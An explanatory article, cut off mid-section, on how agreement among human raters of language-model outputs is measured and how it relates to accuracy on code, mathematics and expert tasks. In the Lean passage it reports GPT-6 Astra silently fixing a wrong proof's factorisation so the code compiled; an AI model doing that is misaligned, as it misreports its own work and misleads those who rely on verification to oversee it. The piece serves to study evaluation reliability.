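# Declining rater agreement on difficult, technical and long-form language-model outputs

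## How is agreement between raters measured, and does it show that they are right?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people called raters to judge the models' answers. Raters mark answers as better or worse, or as acceptable or not. Some are crowdworkers, who are recruited online and don't need to know any particular subject. Others are experts with a qualification in the subject of the answer. Developers use the judgements to compare models and to train new ones.

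Much early rating work dealt with short answers to everyday requests. Models now also write software, work through mathematics and compile long research reports, and researchers have begun to ask whether raters agree less on such material and whether they are right less often. These questions are easily confused, but they can have different answers. Doctors may disagree about which of two treatment plans is better because both are sound, while readers may agree on a false answer because they all missed the same error. Published evidence for a decline is mixed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what the percentages measure.

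### The rating task

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the rating task in nearly its simplest form. A visitor to their public website types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who can't decide may keep chatting before they vote, and the models' names stay hidden until they do. Researchers call such a vote a pairwise preference. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because they saw no easy way to get so many strangers to score by the same standard. By January 2024 the site had gathered around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. The answers averaged 269 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a typical voter was comparing two texts of perhaps 200 words each.

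In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers turn a stock of such choices into a training signal. They start by training a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward R. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, gives the usual formula connecting rewards to votes:

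P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, raters should choose each half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training raises the rewards of the answers raters chose relative to those they rejected, and developers then adjust the language model itself so that its answers get high rewards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where raters differ. A vote for a wrong but well-written answer counts as much as a vote for a correct one, so it can train the model to produce more answers like it.

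### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters can agree by luck. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree on about half of them.

Kappa takes the luck out. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, sets out Cohen's version, which is for two raters:

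kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each choose answer A half the time and answer B the other half. By chance alone, they would both choose A on a quarter of the items and both choose B on another quarter, so they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 70%, the top of the fraction is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and the bottom is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.40, which is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

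Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more raters, using the share of rater pairs that match on each item. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores one third. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with missing ratings, and it can count "A" against "tie" as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B".

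The number of labels has a large effect on kappa. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters compared 100 pairs using four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three gave the same label on 70 pairs, and they gave three different labels on only five. Raw agreement between any two raters was therefore about 78% on average, and the study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. With two evenly used labels instead of four, the same 78% would give a kappa of only 0.57, because raters would agree by chance more often.

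When one label applies to nearly every item, raters can agree on most items and still do no better than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two labels, one of which applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked 200 pairs and agreed on 99.5% of them, but kappa was 0.000. One rater must have given the same label all 200 times and the other 199 times. The raters were not careless, but they had almost nothing to disagree about, so the check gave no evidence on whether they would have picked out the exceptions. On another question in the same study, both raters gave one label to all 400 items, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

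A raw percentage from one study therefore can't be compared with a kappa from another, and two kappas can be compared only loosely when the labels differ in number or balance. James also warns against relying on the usual names for ranges of kappa ("moderate", "substantial"), whose thresholds are not generally accepted.

### What raters manage on ordinary prompts

To check the votes on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the same answers without seeing the models' names. They looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The site's users agreed with an individual expert on 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the comparisons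 with Llama-2-13B and 79.4% of those with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo set, users agreed with one of the experts more often (83.1%) than the other expert did.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts that have no true answer, where a case can be made for either side. They attribute the additional disagreement between users and experts mainly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

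The agreement figures are raw percentages, with no correction for chance, and GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the two experts picked it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. Ignoring ties, two raters who picked it at those rates regardless of what the models wrote would agree about 76% of the time, not far below the experts' 79.4%. Against Llama-2-13B, the same calculation gives 79%, while the experts agreed 89.8% of the time. The calculation is harsh on the experts, who did not know which model was which and so could not have favoured GPT-4-Turbo by name. Still, agreement near 80% is less impressive when one model wins so often.

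In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured agreement under more controlled conditions. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to coding. Six models answered them, and 58 raters, most of them graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters agree on a randomly chosen question. Agreement was 81% on the opening questions and 82% on the follow-ups.

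Both of those figures exclude ties. With ties counted, agreement was 63% and 67%. Part of the drop occurs because raters are less likely to agree by chance with three labels than with two. Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement at 33% with ties and 50% without. But even after correcting for chance, agreement on the opening question is lower with ties (0.45) than without (0.62). Raters tend to vote "tie" when two answers are close, so a researcher who discards ties also discards many of the hard calls, along with every case where one rater picked a winner and the other did not.

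*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for models that answer questions about images. Three experts, all PhD students, labelled 100 battles. They agreed with one another at a rate of 0.77 without ties and 0.59 with them, and the site's users agreed with them at 0.72 and 0.56. Including ties lowered agreement by 16 to 18 points, while replacing an expert with an ordinary user lowered it by three to five, which could be noise in a sample of 100 battles.

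More recently, *TaP* (2025) found a similar level of agreement, with human raters agreeing on nearly 80% of 300 preference pairs, which the study compares with a range of 60% to 75%. So "about 80% without ties" is a fair summary of how often people agree on general chatbot answers. This figure is raw agreement, and it depends on how closely matched the competing models are. Zheng and colleagues showed this effect in the agreement between human raters and GPT-4, which they were testing as an automatic judge. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on about 70% of untied votes when the two models had similar win rates, and on nearly all when one model was far stronger. Comparing agreement on code with agreement on small talk therefore requires first checking whether the models were equally closely matched in both.

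Haldar and Hockenmaier later reanalyzed the 761 MT-Bench examples with at least two human ratings. They report an "accuracy" of 0.827 for the humans but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. They attribute the gap to chance matches, which inflate percentages. That is surely part of the reason, but their measure of accuracy may also contribute. They compare raters with the majority human vote, and if a rater's own vote counts toward that majority, some matches are guaranteed. "Accuracy" is also a loose term here, because nobody had checked whether the majority vote was right.

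### Agreement and accuracy

Accuracy in the stricter sense is the share of a rater's judgements that match a gold label, which is a reference verdict from outside the group of raters. The gold label may be the result of running a program's tests, a known answer, or the finding of careful experts with no time limit. Where no gold label exists, as when raters compare two decent poems, they have nothing to be accurate about, and only their agreement can be measured.

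When a question has a right answer, a short formula relates raters' agreement to their accuracy. Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution is correct. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². Since there are only two labels, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

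| Accuracy of each rater | Raw agreement | Kappa, if "yes" and "no" are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Kappa in the last column equals (2p − 1)², so it falls much faster than accuracy. Raters who are right three times out of four have a kappa of only 0.25, but their votes are still informative. A majority vote of three such raters is right about 84% of the time.

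Under the formula, 80% agreement implies that each rater is right about 89% of the time only if a right answer exists, the raters' errors are independent, and the raters do better than chance. The last condition is needed because two raters who are each right 10% of the time agree 82% of the time, as do two who are each right 90% of the time.

The assumption most likely to fail is that raters make errors independently. Wrong answers from a language model are often plausible, and what misleads one rater may well mislead the next. These shared errors raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose that 20 answers out of 100 contain a flaw that every rater misses, and that on the other 80 each rater is right 95% of the time, independently. Any two raters will agree on about 92 of the 100 answers, but each will be right on only about 76. If raters with that accuracy made independent errors,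 they would agree on only about 64. Adding more raters does not help with the 20 flawed answers, because every rater accepts them.

If one rater learns to spot the hidden flaw, her accuracy rises to 96%, but her agreement with each of her colleagues falls from 92% to 72%. Anyone who looked only at agreement would conclude that rating quality had fallen sharply.

According to James, agreement shows reliability, meaning that raters apply a scheme consistently, but not validity, meaning that they measure what they set out to measure. Raters can agree closely because their guidelines are crude or biased, because tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, or because they are all experts who share a background and its blind spots.

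Haldar and Hockenmaier give an example from SummEval, a dataset in which experts and crowdworkers scored summaries of news articles on four qualities. Alpha among crowdworkers was about 0.5 on each quality. Alpha among experts ranged from 0.398 on relevance, where they agreed less than the crowdworkers did, to 0.798 on factual consistency. Between the two groups, alpha was never above 0.247. At least one group must have been measuring something other than what the task described, and the crowdworkers' agreement with one another did not reveal the problem.

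The same caution applies when models do the rating. *TaP* reports that language models labelling its 300 pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human figure, and that their agreement with humans reached 90.33% at best. The study takes this as a sign that model labels reliably reflect human preferences. That may be so, but models that learned from similar data may also have learned similar mistakes, and their agreement with one another can't rule this out. Agreement can also rise because one rater influences another. When a human's choice on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's verdict. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Those changes would have raised agreement whether or not GPT-4 was right. In a separate test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 with its standard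 instructions accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials.

### Why raters differ

Finer taxonomies exist, but three sources of disagreement account for most of what the studies above describe.

Raters can disagree because one overlooks a false statement that another catches. Users of Chatbot Arena overlooked such statements. A gold label would show which rater is wrong.

Raters can also disagree because they apply different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three can apply their own readings carefully and still cast conflicting votes, without any of them being mistaken about the answer.

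The remaining source of disagreement is near-equal quality. When two answers are about equally good, small and passing considerations decide the vote. On MT-Bench, agreement falls when the models being compared are similar.

Of the three causes of disagreement, only the missed error lowers accuracy. A fall in agreement on technical or long answers could come from any of them. Because models have improved, the pairs that raters now see may often be closer in quality than those from 2023. A low kappa is therefore a reason to look for errors, but it is not evidence of them.

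### Raters who disagree with themselves

Two raters may disagree partly because each would rate the same item differently at different times. Researchers can test this by showing the same person the same item twice, but they seldom do. Haldar and Hockenmaier observed in 2025 that existing benchmarks for generated text had no such data on their human raters.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has since reported a small test of whether raters agree with themselves. After three days, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68.0%. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called that answer "much better", compared with 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so the chance level is below 50%. Raters would be expected to be more consistent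 when their preference is strong, but with so few people and comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

A figure of 68% could arise if raters lean towards one answer with 80:20 odds and in effect draw afresh each time. A rater like this would repeat her own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two raters with the same lean would agree with each other equally often. Their votes can therefore conflict even when their opinions don't differ. In response, the study tested its reward model only on "much better" choices. The model predicted 72.8% of those, about as often as people confirmed such choices themselves.

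Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in existing data. In the PRISM dataset, people scored model answers on a 100-point scale, and some scored near-identical exchanges more than once. Among 683 such pairs, the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in 136, about one in five. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One rater scored a routine greeting and reply 10, then 50, then 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. That is hard to reconcile with one in five overall unless a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs or the median excludes some raters, so the one-in-five figure seems safer to use.

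In their other dataset, PluriHarms, people score how harmful a request is. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that many ratings express no settled preference. They concede that raters are probably consistent when one answer is clearly better. Most of their evidence comes from greetings, opinions and judgements of harm, so it does not show how consistent a rater would be when checking a proof.

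Repeat ratings can also serve as quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving raters the same item a second time and writing the rate of matching labels into their contract, on the reasoning that a committed rater will be consistent over time. This check needs no expert to supply the right answer, but without one it cannot detect a consistent mistake. A rater who always picked the longer answer would pass, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that one who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would too.

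Language models make it easy to see that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because an experimenter can control how consistent they are. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge the same material three times. On MT-Bench, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to its article, the researchers then turned off the random sampling that makes a model's output vary, so each model gave the same verdict every time. Each model scored slightly lower against the human labels than its own average with random sampling on.

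## Do raters agree less, or err more, on code and mathematics?

A rater's judgment of code or mathematics can often be right or wrong, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof either establishes its theorem or has a gap. This should help raters agree, since it leaves less room for differences of taste than a poem or a piece of advice does. But a flaw affects a rater's verdict only if she finds it, which may take an hour and knowledge of a specific software library.

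Agreement is a poor measure of how often raters find such flaws, because raters who nearly always miss a flaw agree as often as raters who nearly always find it. As flaws get harder to find, agreement can therefore fall and then rise, while accuracy keeps falling. Studies are most useful when the researchers knew where the flaws were.

### Reviewers and hidden bugs

OpenAI ran such a study on its own contractors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared them with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to critique code. The models are long out of date, but the contractors came from the pool that supplied training data for ChatGPT, so the results bear directly on the quality of real ratings.

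Contractors inserted subtle mistakes into code that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python, so that the location of each bug was known. They described each mistake as if they had caught it in a code review, and this description served as the gold label. OpenAI also asked them to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which biased the test against the models.

A second person then reviewed the code. These reviewers were contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. The code was also fairly short, since answers in the study's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens. The reviewers still caught substantially fewer of the inserted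 bugs than CriticGPT, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT when the researchers prompted it for a critique.

McAleese and colleagues read through the human reviews and offer three explanations, in order of importance:

1. The contractors wrote short reviews. They made fewer comments than the models did, and the researchers found throughout the project that the more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to include the bug.
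2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

If the order is right, much of the shortfall came from how people did the job, and better instructions or different incentives might reduce it. But the order is a judgement from reading the reviews, and no experiment varied review length or reviewers' knowledge to see which mattered more. McAleese and colleagues also think it "surely possible" to find people who would beat the models, and claim only that their reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI used.

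The result may not fully extend to ordinary ratings, because the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than those contractors had previously caught in ChatGPT's code. The study's other test set has the opposite bias, because it contains only bugs that a person had already found. On that set, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, whereas on inserted bugs they preferred model critiques in more than 80%. Neither set shows what share of a model's natural bugs reviewers miss, because there is no record of the bugs that every reviewer missed.

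A smaller experiment in the same study measured raters' accuracy without relying on agreement between them. The researchers took hard programming problems with test suites and sampled ChatGPT's answers until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and reading a model's critiques did not help significantly. These conditions were harsher than in the 50-minute reviews, and the researchers had sought out pairs that people would find difficult. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that raters err more on harder code.

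Ratings that look settled may also contain errors that raters share. McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to critique answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating dropped that far only 6% of the time.

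The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have believed in a problem that didn't exist. Most of these tasks also did not involve code. But the 6% alone would have looked like excellent agreement, even though the review that produced it clearly missed some real faults.

### Telling raters what the bug is

The study did measure agreement when the same contractors compared pairs of critiques. Raters often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was poorly rated code from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug and they could read a description of the bug before choosing. They also agreed more on the narrow question of whether a critique had pointed out that bug than on questions such as whether it contained nitpicks.

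Raters may disagree about code partly because they don't know what is wrong with it. Once they have a description of the bug, they need only check whether a critique mentions it. The comparison is flawed, though, because the code with a description also had a different kind of bug, and a severe bug may make the better critique obvious with or without a description. A cleaner test would show the same code to two groups of raters and give the description to only one.

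Critics did much worse when McAleese and colleagues trained them only on comparisons of unmodified code. The researchers suspect that the lower agreement on those comparisons produced a worse reward model.

Contractors also wrote reviews starting from a draft that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted these comments, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were substantially more comprehensive than unaided ones, and raters preferred them in 60% of comparisons. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews but more than unaided human reviews. So CriticGPT supplied most of the true complaints, and the contractors improved on its reviews mainly by removing false ones.

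### A dataset with no decline

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, provides the best counter-evidence. It presents more than 40,000 comparisons of model answers, divided into general, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), code and multilingual subsets. Raters chose one of six labels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could also mark both answers as invalid.

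The study measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. When two raters pick opposite winners and each calls their choice "slightly better", the disagreement counts at most a ninth as much as it would if each had said "much better". On this measure, agreement was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for STEM and 0.897 for code. Only the multilingual subset was lower, at 0.857.

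This comparison between subjects is fair in several respects. All raters used the same scale, one company recruited the raters for the general, STEM and code subsets, and the labels in those subsets had a similar spread. Code answers were somewhat longer than general ones (about 2,100 characters against 1,700). If technical material made agreement collapse regardless of who was rating, some sign of that should have appeared here.

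But the raters' qualifications differed between subsets. STEM raters needed a degree in a relevant subject, and code raters needed work experience in software engineering. All raters could search the internet. The figures may therefore show that raters with relevant expertise agree about code as much as less specialised raters agree about general prompts. Agreement could still drop sharply from general prompts to code among people without that expertise.

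Wang and colleagues also filtered the data before publishing it. Each comparison had three to five raters, and they kept only the three ratings closest to one another. They dropped the whole comparison if any rater had marked both answers as invalid, or if the remaining three ratings still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They explain that such a gap suggests either a very subjective task or raters who missed something important. This filter is sensible for training data, but it removes the cases that someone studying disagreement would want to count.

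The filter can raise kappa a great deal, even for raters who ignore the answers. Suppose three people choose among the six labels at random. Only 60 of the 216 possible combinations of their choices stay within two points, so the filter discards 72% of the comparisons. In the rest, two raters' scores have an average squared difference of 1.47, compared with 8.6 for two scores drawn independently from the remaining labels. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 1.47/8.6, or 0.83.

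NVIDIA's raters were certainly not guessing, because reward models trained on their choices beat the best earlier results on two benchmarks by about ten percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. But a subset where raters disagreed more could lose more comparisons to filtering and end up with much the same kappa. To learn whether code was harder to agree on, we would need the agreement before filtering and the share of comparisons removed from each subset.

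A kappa of 0.897 also doesn't show that the raters picked the working program. Their guidelines for judging code included whether it had enough comments and followed established style. Two engineers can easily agree that one program has better comments while both overlook the same bug.

### Grading proofs written by models

For mathematics, some agreement figures were measured before any such filter was applied. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, or reached the final stages of selection for it. Most of the problems came from school-level competitions. About a tenth of the proofs were marked by two judges each, and the two verdicts matched for 90.4% of these.

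The models' proofs were correct 43% of the time, so two judges marking at random in that proportion would agree on 51% of them. If the double-graded proofs had a similar balance of correct and incorrect, kappa was about 0.80. This is higher than the chance-corrected agreement of 0.62 for general questions on MT-Bench, excluding ties, although marking one proof is a different task from comparing two answers. On this evidence, qualified people agree on competition proofs at least as well as ordinary raters agree on chat responses.

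The judges worked under good conditions. They helped write the guidelines, and a pilot phase exposed ambiguities before the main work began. Where an official solution existed, they could usually consult it. They could also decline to grade a proof that was too complex or convoluted, which probably removed some of the proofs that were hardest to grade.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that judges err independently. The estimate is sensitive to that assumption. If a further 5% of the proofs contained a flaw that every judge missed, the error rate would be about 10% with the same level of agreement.

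Such flaws are plausible, because the study's coordinator investigated the disagreements and found that most came from one judge overlooking an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. An error that both judges overlooked would have produced no disagreement to investigate. For much of the project, the judges also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, one of the models whose proofs they were grading. The researchers checked that judges did not start agreeing more with o4-mini's own verdicts, but this doesn't rule out both judges missing problems that the list left out.

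Agreement looks very different when raters use a finer scale. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted errors by hand into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each error meant to lose particular marks. Two annotators then graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. For a larger collection, a language model inserted the errors, and two experts graded a sample of 50. Because the errors in both sets were inserted, they may be easier or harder to find than errors in proofs that a model wrote from scratch. For comparison, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports how often graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of students' proofs.

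| Study | Proofs | Scale | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Written by models | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | – |
| *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* | Written by students | Rubric levels | 86.7% | – |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Errors inserted by people | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Errors inserted by a model | 0 to 7 | 51% | 100% |

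Most of the fall in agreement from 90% to 58% may come from replacing two possible grades with eight. Weighted kappa was 0.76 on the solutions with errors inserted by people and 0.78 on the others. In the final row, the experts never differed from each other by more than a point, yet in about 17% of cases the grade that the model had aimed for was more than a point from theirs. The experts may have overlooked some of the planted errors, or the model may have planted the wrong ones, and the experts' agreement doesn't show whether their grades were accurate.

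### Research-level proofs

For research problems, there are few graders and the proofs are new. The First Proof project collects problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, gives them to AI systems and has specialists review the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. Each solution was assigned to two or three of the thirty referees, who did not know which system had written it. They graded solutions as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

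A later benchmark gives a rough idea of how often the referees agreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) drops one of the four systems, whose proofs were full of errors, and keeps only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. That leaves 16 of the 29 or 30 proofs that the other three systems submitted. If the rest were dropped only because of disagreement, the referees agreed on just over half. They would probably have agreed more often on the excluded system, since a proof with many errors is easy to reject. This estimate is too indirect to rely on heavily, but it is well below the agreement rate that the olympiad judges reached with two grades.

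Some of the disputes must have been about standards. Abouzaid and colleagues report that several referees asked the editors where the boundaries between the four grades were. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has different standards for two kinds of proof. Omitting a nontrivial argument is a substantial error under its olympiad policy, even if the overall strategy is clear. The same omission is minor under its policy for First Proof solutions if the writer states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it. Two referees used to these different standards could understand the same gap equally well and still disagree about whether the proof should pass.

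*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs with 48 expert graders, tries to build this distinction into its scale. A proof with a fundamental logical failure scores 0.25, and one with a lapse in exposition scores 0.9. Two experts grade each proof where possible. A third settles disagreements, such as those over severity, but does not see proofs that the first two agree on because both missed the same gap.

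Research proofs written by models seem likely to cause such misses. First Proof's referees repeatedly found that the systems worked through routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who samples a few steps will mostly find sound ones. The project's first batch was not formally graded, but Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they came out.

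The third batch, released in October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero, to penalize systems for making experts read bad proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved seven. As systems improve, raw agreement between referees may rise even if the referees are no better at judging proofs. Two referees who accepted every ProofCouncil solution unread would have agreed on all ten and been right on nine. The false positive rate, the share of wrong proofs that referees accept as correct, is more informative, but when nine in ten answers are correct, there are few wrong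 proofs to estimate it from.

### Machine-checked proof

An alternative to asking more referees to check a mathematical proof is to write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A mathematician or a model writes every step in a form that a computer can check, and the program compiles only if each step follows from earlier ones. If the file contains no placeholders for missing steps and no extra assumptions, a theorem that compiles has been proved, and this doesn't depend on how alert or experienced its readers are.

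Until recently, models were much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. On one set of competition problems in 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many in plain language as the best specialised system did in formal code. This has since changed considerably. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection comprised 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

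Human review works poorly at this scale. If 3,000 of those attempts had ended in wrong proofs and referees had accepted one in twenty, 150 false results would have entered the collection. The manuscripts were also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A rater who can't understand a proof can't judge whether it is correct, but Lean can check it just as easily as a readable one.

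Many of the manuscripts lacked this protection. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but thought some contained errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

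Errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Lean can catch sign errors that referees overlook, provided that the Lean code follows the written argument.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why that proviso matters with a simple example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The paper gives a wrong proof of this true statement, factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the wrong proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation without saying so, and the code compiled. Anyone who took that as evidence that the written proof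 was correct would have accepted a wrong proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof announced in September that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written paper claims to bound a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5, and its proof uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, a bound in the Lean code depends on a quantity that is missing from the paper's version.

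None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If ratings are used to train models, a Lean check can serve as the reward for proving a theorem, but rewarding the written explanation still requires someone to compare it with the code. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians meant, because Lean will also verify a proof of a slightly different statement.

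Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. Their theorem concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out reliable translation of most ordinary ones. A few specialists still have to do the remaining checks. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, has sound foundations. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct.

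## What changes when judging an answer takes expert knowledge?

A test suite can settle whether a program works, and Lean can check a formal proof. Raters in medicine, law or nutrition rarely have such a check, so the closest thing to a gold label is usually a qualified expert's opinion. Whether it is fair to treat that opinion as the truth and everyone else's as an approximation depends on how much experts notice that other raters miss, and on how much experts agree with one another.

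### What experts notice

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had done some work in it. The experts made 260 judgements, each comparing two answers to a question from Reddit. One answer was a popular human answer, and the other was either a less popular human answer or one written by GPT-3, a model that is now very old. The experts said they spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and they wrote a paragraph to justify each choice.

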